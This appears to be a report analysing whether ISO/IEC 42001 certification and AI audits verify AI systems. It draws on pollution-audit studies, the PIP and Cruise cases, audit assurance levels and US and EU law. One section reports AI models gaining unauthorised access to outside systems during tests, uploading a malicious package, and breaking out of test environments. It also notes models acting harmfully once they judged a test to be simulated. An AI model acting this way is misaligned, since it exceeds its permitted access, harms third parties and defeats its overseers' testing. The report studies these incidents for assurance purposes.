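An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose a region has 200 well-run factories with two accidents a year each, and 800 badly run ones with six. Certificates go to 100 of the well-run factories and 40 of the badly run ones. The 140 certified factories average 3.1 accidents a year, and the other 860 average 5.5. The certified factories have 43 per cent fewer accidents, even though certification didn't prevent any.

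Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of similar size, industry and past performance, but this works only for traits they can measure. If careful managers are more likely to seek a certificate and better at preventing accidents, some bias remains when no database records how careful they are.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (April 2005), Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for such hidden traits. They used records on 3,709 US facilities that count as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They examined how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of air pollution rules, including the procedural rules in its permit.

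They first estimated how likely each facility was to join ISO 14001 from factors such as its size, industry, past violations, inspections and state laws. They then estimated the effect of joining on later compliance, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both.

The average facility was in breach 11.4 per cent of the time, or about 2.7 months in two years. Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced this by 7.7 percentage points, or 1.8 months. The estimated effect is large but imprecise, as the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about a week to almost three and a half months.

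Potoski and Prakash's figures imply that, other things being equal, the facilities most likely to become certified had been in breach for nearly half of 1995 and 1996. Facilities that had always complied were less likely to do so, as were those that never had. This does not fit very well with the idea that the best-run plants certify. Potoski and Prakash suggest that companies in the middle may have the most to gain from a better reputation.

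To correct for unmeasured traits, they used a facility's earlier emissions to help predict whether it would join, and assumed that these emissions had no other effect on its later compliance. They defend this assumption on the grounds that US air rules mostly prescribe control technology and reporting procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a plant that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain, and so more ways to break a rule. The result held when they dropped the assumption, although the correction then relied entirely on their assumption about how the unmeasured traits were distributed, which is hard to check.

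I would add a doubt about the outcome itself if this were a court case, because regulators decide whether a facility is in breach.

Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine environmental regulators, who all saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. One said very few of them would give certified facilities "an auto pass". But even a little leniency would improve certified facilities' records without any change in their operations.

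*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The study covered over 3,000 major sources of air pollution and accounted for earlier emissions, past compliance and the decision to join. The "weak sword" of the title is the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions.

Other studies have found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, including *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* by King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005). Nemati and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes. A heavy polluter may adopt the standard mainly to reduce public pressure and inspections, while a very clean plant that adopts it has little pollution left to cut.

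*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviews research published between 1996 and 2015. Of 2,796 potentially relevant papers, 94 met its standards of relevance and rigour. Boiral and colleagues describe the findings in this literature as often contradictory, partly because researchers have no agreed measure of environmental performance, so one study may measure waste and another the company's public image. They also think the literature as a whole is too optimistic, because many studies use similar methods, concentrate on benefits and come from a few countries.

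Part of the disagreement may come from what companies do after they decide to certify. Some change how they work, while others write the required documents and carry on as before. Certified facilities that implement ISO 14001 well have had better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that implement it poorly have not. A study's average result therefore depends on how many of each it includes. Outsiders can't use the certificate to tell the two kinds of facility apart, because both hold the same one.

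### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors are supposed to tell these companies apart, but the companies choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change to this arrangement in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports the readings. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their right to work if they filed false reports.

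In practice, hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about US$480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

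1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

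The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also did backchecks at a sample of these plants so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, the backchecks found 44 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but the auditors reported only about 16 per cent above it. The auditors therefore left out nearly two-thirds of the violations.

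The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For particles such as soot and dust, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the backchecks. An invented reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble and attracts less attention than a very low one.

| Result near the end of the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
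|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. Because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, more honest auditors signing up for the new system cannot fully explain the drop.

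#### What the plants did

More accurate reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

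The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They give good reasons for believing the high readings, including the plants' long records of violations, but the smaller figures are a reason to treat the average with some caution.

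Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy started to affect pay, which suggests that linking the two had its own effect. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the results may weaken after the two years they measured, for example if the people doing the backchecks start colluding with the auditors.

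### PIP and the product nobody tested

An honest auditor can also miss a serious fault. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had audited and approved PIP's quality system under European law. French inspectors discovered the fraud when they visited the factory in 2010.

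In a 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. In those years its auditors never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had told staff to deceive the auditors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

PIP could show the auditors documents for a product it was not always making. Laboratory testing of implants bought from a hospital supplier might have exposed this, as might comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. Neither check depends on the company's own account of its procedures. But deliberate fraud is an extreme case, and this one does not show how often quality-system audits fail.

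### Lessons for AI audits

Clients choose and pay their auditors in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, as they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets. The Gujarat figures are still not an estimate of how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits are false, because the auditors there worked in a different industry, under a different regulator and at prices that often did not cover the work.

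Accreditation provides some of the oversight that was missing in Gujarat, but auditors know when an accreditation body is observing them. Backchecks are done after an audit, without warning, so auditors have a reason to be careful in every audit.

An accreditation body could do something similar for AI by sending a second team to repeat parts of a random fifth of a certifier's audits. At the personal-loan company from the earlier sections, the second team might ask for the same months of rereading records, recalculate the share of wrongful refusals and compare its results with the first team's report. If the first team had recorded 12 complete months and the second found four missing, the accreditation body would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

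Backchecking an AI audit would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a fault is major or minor, and the lender may have changed its model between visits. Backchecks would work best for facts, such as whether a record exists or a calculation is correct, and less well for judgements about whether a risk assessment is good enough.

Random assignment also has a drawback when auditors need time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years may be better in such settings. This seems sensible for a company with hundreds of AI systems, especially while few auditors know the technology well. A central fund could still pay the auditors, so that the company could not threaten to hire someone else.

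Price is a simpler warning sign. In Gujarat, comparing the usual fee with the cost of the measurements was enough to raise suspicion. ISO/IEC 42006 gives certifiers a method for calculating audit time, so a buyer could make a similar comparison if certificates stated how many days the auditors spent. Snowflake's certificate, for example, does not include this figure.

Better audits may not be enough to improve AI systems. Plants in Gujarat had to meet official pollution limits, and the state regulator could shut down those that broke them. The plants most at risk of closure made most of the cuts in pollution. The lender, however, chose its own limit for wrongful refusals. If it fails an honest audit, it may lose its certificate, but whether that matters depends on the bank that asked for the certificate.

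Researchers could also test the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 directly. Suppose a government offers to pay for certification, and 400 companies apply but the budget covers only 200. If the government chooses the 200 by lottery, the two groups should be similar at the start. An independent laboratory could then measure outcomes such as error rates in hiring or lending models, in both groups, before certification and two years later. The companies should not choose the measures or know the test cases in advance. If the certified group improved more, selection could not easily explain the difference.

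## Whether an audited process verifies an AI system

No one has yet run such a trial. A bank that trusts the lender's scoring model because the lender holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore relying on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The organisation meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.
2. An independent auditor has confirmed this.
3. Organisations with such processes build AI systems that meet stakeholders' expectations.
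4. If a system falls short, the organisation finds the fault and corrects it.
5. Therefore the organisation's AI systems are trustworthy.

Here "trustworthy" means able to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, as ISO defines it. The first two premises are about an organisation and the conclusion is about its AI systems, so the argument depends on the third and fourth premises to connect them.

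### Does the organisation conform?

An organisation can conform while leaving out the system a buyer cares about. IBM's certificate, for example, applies to its Granite language models, so customers learn little from it about other IBM products that use AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call a related mistake "portfolio blindness". Auditors may find a developer's best-known product well controlled, while the developer also runs internal research models, partner previews and custom versions for particular customers, some of which are riskier.

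The scope can also leave out part of a system. Meridian Robotics, the fictional operator that Surve and colleagues assessed, excludes its fleet's communication network from its AI management system, although the network carries the robots' stop commands.

A defender of certification can reply that buyers can read the scope on the certificate. An auditor could also challenge an exclusion like Meridian's, because clause 4 requires an organisation to consider the relevant issues before it sets the scope. The first premise is therefore reasonable if limited to the systems in scope, but the conclusion then needs the same limit.

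### What did the auditor confirm?

Auditors work from samples, and the organisation they audit pays them. Certification bodies warn against reading too much into the result. EY CertifyPoint (2026) states on a quality-management certificate for Google that it does not vouch for how well the company performs against the standard, because such audits rely on samples. Financial auditors have a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest.

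But an audit can be informative without being complete. If the lender had never reread any refusals, it would have to invent a year of records and coach its loan officers to pass, without knowing which months the auditor would choose or whom they would interview. Some companies do deceive auditors on that scale, as PIP did with its implants. Carelessness is probably more common, and a sample is likely to reveal it if it is widespread in the company.

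So it is fair to accept that the auditor is probably right, but even a perfect audit would confirm only that the lender meets the standard.

### Do good processes produce good systems?

Auditing a process reveals less about a machine learning model than about some manufactured goods. If a steelworks heats every bolt to the same temperature for the same time, the bolts will have nearly the same strength, so an inspector can learn a good deal about them from the furnace records. Machine learning developers, however, train a model on examples and then have to find out how it behaves. They can document their data, follow their training procedure and obtain every approval, and the model can still have a fault that appears in none of their records.

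Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe such a case in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt a model that sorts facial expressions into anger, fear, calm and surprise for an interactive art installation. Its documentation reported an accuracy of about 54 per cent. In further tests, the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it assigned all four emotions equal probability. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four categories of ln 4, or about 1.39.

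The model was still right about twice as often as random guessing, but its confidence scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. An auditor who only checked that the team had recorded accuracy would have missed this. This was one small model that the researchers assessed themselves, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

The first of three replies to this objection is that a good process includes testing. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on verification and validation, and a team that applied it well might have found the low confidence scores. That is true, but the value of the process then depends on which tests the team chooses and what results it accepts.

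The second reply, from Brundage and colleagues, is that testing a system without examining the organisation can also mislead. A week after the test, the developer may change a filter, a tool or the model's instructions, so people no longer use the system the auditors examined. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Someone has to control such changes, which is a management task.

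The third reply is that a certificate can be evidence without being proof. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a lender's model meets expectations. Suppose also that 50 per cent of lenders with good models hold certificates, compared with 30 per cent of lenders with bad ones. Once the buyer learns that this lender has a certificate, the chance rises to:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.71

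If lenders with good and bad models were equally likely to hold certificates, the chance would stay at 60 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for ISO/IEC 42001, and the evidence on older management standards is mixed. The third premise therefore describes a plausible tendency at best. It can justify somewhat more confidence in a certified company's systems, but not the conclusion that any particular system meets expectations.

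### Does the organisation find and correct its faults?

Correction works fairly well for the lender, which can reread the applications when it discovers wrongful refusals and offer the loans, although some applicants will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price. Correction works much less well when harm is quick and permanent. A company can repair a vehicle's software after a crash, but the repair protects only people who encounter the vehicle later.

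The organisation also has to notice a fault before it can correct it, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets it decide what to monitor. The correction can create new faults, since retraining a model to treat self-employed applicants better may change its decisions about other applicants.

Defenders of the standard can fairly say that no method of assurance prevents every fault, and that an organisation required to look for the causes of faults will probably repeat fewer mistakes than one that isn't. This supports the claim that the organisation will improve over time more than the claim that its current system is trustworthy.

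### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian. The crash is a useful case for examining what an audit could have shown, but it is not an example of certification failing. Cruise could not have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, because ISO and IEC did not publish the standard until that December.

Surve and colleagues assess a company in two stages. In the first, they give each of their 159 questions a verdict like those an ISO auditor would give, from conformity to a major nonconformity. In the second, they keep that verdict and add a fuller diagnosis:

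- which part of the system or organisation the finding concerns;
- how well developed the practice is, with scores from 0 to 4 for five aspects, including monitoring;
- how well developed it should be, given the possible harm;
- what the company should do next.

Meridian conformed on nearly 90 per cent of the questions, but the second stage showed that some of the conforming practices were weak. The company averaged 2.78 for traceability (how well evidence supports a practice) but only 1.86 for monitoring. Its monitoring score for its robots' sensors and perception was 0.8.

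The assessment of Cruise used public reports about the crash, which contained enough information to answer 51 of the 159 questions. It found 50 nonconformities and one conformity. Investigators write about what went wrong and seldom describe routine work that went well, so this result doesn't show that Cruise managed almost everything badly.

Two of the findings show what the second stage adds:

| Subject | First-stage verdict | Where the weakness lay | Type of action recommended |
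|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and disclosure | Major nonconformity | Governance | Monitor disclosures for omissions |
| Behaviour after a collision | Major nonconformity | Decision-making software | Validate the control logic and make the vehicle stay still or fail safely |

An auditor would list two equally serious nonconformities under different clauses, but the fuller diagnosis shows that managers need to fix one and engineers the other. Surve and colleagues also found weaknesses in perception and human supervision, including doubt about whether remote staff had the time and authority to stop the vehicle from moving again.

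If Cruise had been certified, it could have had a documented procedure for collisions, and an auditor could have confirmed that staff followed it. The first two premises would then have been true, but the third would have been false in this case because the taxi encountered a situation its software was not prepared for. Cruise recalled the collision detection system in November 2023, which could protect other pedestrians, but only after one had been injured.

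A direct test of the taxi could also have missed the fault, because testers would have found it only if someone had thought to put a dummy under a stopped car.

The study does not show that a fuller diagnosis would have prevented the crash. When the researchers coded the answers, they already knew what had happened, and they used the same reports to judge whether the method captured the main problems. One analyst drew up the questions, and the paper gives no evidence that other assessors would reach the same findings.

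### Claude's entry into outside systems

Anthropic, a certified developer, disclosed a different kind of incident in July 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

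When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its framework. It later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as what later occurred. Its testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

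The certificate implies that when Schellman audited Anthropic, the company had a conforming management system for whatever was in scope. It does not imply that Anthropic's tests covered every important situation or that its models would stay within bounds. The incidents also do not show that Schellman made a mistake, that a gap in the management system caused them, or that certification made them more or less likely.

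They do illustrate the premise about correcting faults. Once it knew about a fault, Anthropic responded thoroughly, searching its records, notifying the affected parties, adding new tests and agreeing to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. But its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August, seven months later.

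CEPA, a policy think tank, also lists OpenAI among the companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although OpenAI's own compliance list from July 2026 does not include the standard. That month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. If OpenAI does hold a certificate, its meaning would be just as limited.

### What verifying a system takes

To verify a system directly, someone needs a stated requirement, a test method, a threshold and access. For a driverless taxi, these might be:

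- Requirement: after hitting a person, the taxi stays still until a member of staff confirms that nobody is underneath or touching it.
- Test method: engineers stage collisions with dummies, varying the dummy's size and position, the light and the weather.
- Threshold: the taxi moves too early in fewer than one in 10,000 collisions.
- Access: the testers can use a taxi with the same software as those on the road, read its logs and choose the scenarios themselves.

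Without the threshold, the testers could report how often the taxi moved but not whether it passed. They would also need access to the current software, or they might verify a version that nobody uses any more. Even a taxi that passed might need validation, since staying still on a railway crossing would be wrong.

### ISO/IEC standards for measurement and testing

SC 42 has written a good deal about how to measure AI systems. The status of each document below comes from ISO's work programme as of June 2026.

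| Document | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A quality model, which names the qualities to specify and measure | Published; new edition past its enquiry vote |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | An overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | How to use mathematical proof to assess robustness | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | How to use statistics to assess robustness | Draft past its enquiry vote |
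| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | How to measure the performance of systems that sort cases into classes | Published; a broader standard is in preparation |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | An overview of testing AI systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail | Early draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Assessing the reliability of AI systems | Early draft |

The published documents cover terms and methods, and none is designed to set a general pass mark for AI systems. A tester can use ISO/IEC 25059 to decide which qualities to examine and TS 4213 to measure a classifier's errors, but the passing threshold has to come from a law, a contract or the developer. The two early drafts may change a good deal before publication.

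The mathematical methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 can cover more cases than ordinary tests. Suppose a network correctly recognises a stop sign in a photograph. Engineers may be able to prove that it will still do so if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2 per cent, in any combination, although there are too many combinations to test one by one. But the proof applies only to that photograph and that kind of change, so it does not cover a sign with snow on it. NIST's draft outline on testing notes that such proofs are generally infeasible for large models.

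Standards bodies can set numerical targets. IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard on functional safety, sets them for safety functions such as an emergency shutdown. At its strictest level, a function that is seldom needed must fail, on average, fewer than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Such a target is possible partly because the function has a narrow purpose and a clear definition of failure, whereas a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, law and cooking has neither.

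The emotion-recognition study shows why a threshold also needs a stated population. Autischer and colleagues used a minimum accuracy of 60 per cent. Their improved model passed with 68.2 per cent, but its accuracy was only 45.6 per cent for people aged 70 or over. They accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience, and said that the problem would need fixing before certification for other uses. That is reasonable for an art installation, but a care home that saw only the overall result could easily buy the wrong system.

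### How many tests are enough

The taxi's threshold of one in 10,000 demands a lot of testing. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000. The chance of passing one trial is then 0.9999, and the chance of passing n independent trials in a row is 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower, a run without failures has to be so long that a taxi with this rate would complete it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

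0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure, a number they can estimate by dividing three by the threshold failure rate. If each staged collision took ten minutes, the tests would last about 208 days without a break. If the taxi failed once, the testers would need about 47,400 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. For a threshold of one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

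Many AI tests are much cheaper than staged collisions, and a company can put 30,000 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon. Making the trials independent and representative is harder.

Suppose the engineers stage 30 different scenarios and repeat each one 1,000 times. If the outcome depends only on the scenario, the repetitions add no information, and the engineers have just 30 trials. If they see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the taxi fails in fewer than about 9.5 per cent of such scenarios.

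The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the taxi passes all 30,000 trials, which take place in daylight, but fails one time in 100 at night, when a fifth of real collisions happen. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 500, or 20 times the threshold.

A low failure rate also gives less protection against people who are trying to cause a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one of every 10,000 attempts to obtain them. A person who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each attempt may need far fewer.

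Such evidence is weaker still when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in 2026, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore warned that the results might not carry over to the real world.

Testing is still useful despite these limits. One failure in the first ten trials would show that the taxi needs work. Testers can also concentrate on the most dangerous situations, and engineers can use what they know about the design to rule out some failures. But a test report should state the number of trials, how the testers chose them and which conditions they left out, none of which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to include.

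### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the most advanced AI systems and the companies that develop them. The auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level auditors take less on trust.

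| Level | Typical length | What auditors can do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Run their own tests on several versions of a system and read some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests, switch off safeguards, interview staff and check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
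| 3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision and monitor changes continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice and verify the computing hardware, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

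The cost estimates are loose, as the authors stress. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Even at level 1, auditors test the system themselves, which ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not require. They might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is more useful to outsiders than a certificate because it concerns the system and includes the length of the search. At level 2, auditors also check whether the company picked only its most favourable test results.

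METR's investigation of the Claude incidents has some features of a level 2 audit. It was initially planned to last eight weeks, and METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview staff, who may share confidential information. But it began after the harm had occurred and focuses on particular incidents.

#### Costs and objections

The most obvious difficulty is cost. A level 1 audit would be a small expense for a leading AI developer, but it could cost the 60-person lender more than its scoring model is worth. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop the most advanced systems, excluding those that only use them. The lender would do better to pay a statistician to test its model on borrowers whose data the developers had never seen.

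Deep access can also create risks. An auditor who can examine a model's internal workings might leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments, having auditors work on the company's premises, and penalties for misuse. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an auditor run tests while both sides keep their information private, but only on small systems that customers do not use.

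Other objections also apply to ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Developers who know the criteria may improve their scores without making their systems safer. Findings can go out of date within days when a developer changes its system. Auditors who depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient.

To answer the first objection, Brundage and colleagues propose keeping some tests secret and letting auditors choose their own methods. To keep findings current, they want each one to list its assumptions and lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees company accounting in the United States, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

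These answers are sensible but mostly untested. Nobody has compared developers at different assurance levels to see whether deeper audits lead to fewer incidents. Several of the paper's many co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, which could gain business if governments or customers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to ask for evidence from pilot projects before making the more expensive levels compulsory, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

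The easiest part to adopt would be the way auditors report their results. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to have a public summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. Certification bodies could publish something similar for ISO/IEC 42001, including whether the auditors tested any AI system themselves. The summary for the lender's model might well show that they had not, and the bank would then know that it still had to arrange a test.

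## What happens when laws and buyers rely on the standards

Several legislatures have written the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 into law, although conformity with either is weak evidence that a particular AI system works well. A company that ignores a voluntary text named in a statute may lose a legal defence or break a duty, depending on how the statute uses the text.

### Four legal uses of a voluntary text

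A law can require companies to consider a standard. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies using high-risk AI systems to run a risk management programme that "must be reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A company with such a duty may depart from the standard if it has good reasons. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 similarly requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework into account. The policy is due only after the operator has deployed the system, so AI could be running a power station before the policy is written.

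A law can also require companies to disclose how they use standards. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify which standards to adopt, but developers must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

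Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, also in effect since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defence against liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. The act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could argue that it qualifies. A company that discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing or from someone's report has a defence without following any framework.

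The fourth use is a presumption of compliance. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems that conform to certain European standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity with" the legal requirements those standards cover. A regulator can still challenge such a system, but it has to prove that the system falls short.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Only harmonised standards do. The European Commission requests these from European standards bodies and then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Even if those bodies adopt an ISO text as a European standard, it gives no presumption unless it is listed. The content of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the Act well either. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to control each system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and each system has to meet requirements on matters such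 as accuracy and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation and lets it choose its own risk criteria. European committees have therefore been writing separate standards, including prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. A certified company can reuse many of its records to comply with the Act, but it still has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements.

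### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado went furthest in giving the two frameworks legal weight. Its 2024 act was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race or disability. The act covered AI systems that make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, or that are a substantial factor in those decisions.

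The personal-loan company from earlier sections would have been subject to the act if it lent to people in Colorado. Small companies were exempt from some duties, but only if they had fewer than 50 full-time employees and did not train the system on their own data. The lender has 60 employees and built its own model. It would have had to:

- use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination;
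- run the risk management programme;
- assess the model's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check every year that the model was not causing discrimination;
- give refused applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

If the lender fulfilled its duties under the act and any rules the attorney general added, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with evidence. Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 alone would not have created the presumption, because the risk programme was only one of the duties.

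The act also contained an affirmative defence, a set of facts that protects a defendant who can prove them. Suppose the lender's internal review uncovered the gap in error rates between older and younger borrowers described earlier, and the gap violated the act. To use the defence, the lender would have had to prove that it had discovered the violation through internal review, user feedback or adversarial testing, and had cured it. It would also have had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one the attorney general had designated.

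This defence worked only against the attorney general. Applicants could not sue under the act, but an older applicant could still have sued under other discrimination laws, where the lender could not have used the defence.

#### Problems with the wording

The Colorado General Assembly listed the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives in the clause on risk programmes but joined them with "and" in the clause on the defence. A company that had built its programme around one of them might therefore have discovered, after a violation, that it needed both for the defence. It could have argued that its framework qualified alone as "another" recognised framework, but that reading is awkward because the clause had just named the two together.

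The AI RMF has no pass mark, so it is also unclear what complying with it would mean. A company and the attorney general could have disagreed about how many subcategories were enough to comply, and a judge would have had to decide.

Referring to the "latest version" kept the law up to date without a new vote, but it also let NIST, a federal agency, change the conditions of a defence under state law. If NIST removed much of the guidance on fairness in the revision that the White House ordered, companies could have used the new version to defend themselves against claims under a state anti-discrimination law. They would still have needed ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard sets no limit on differences in error rates.

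The act did not require a certificate or an outside audit. The attorney general could demand the lender's risk policy, impact assessments and related records, but the act exempted these from Colorado's open records law. Applicants could read only the summary on the lender's website and the notices about their own cases.

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

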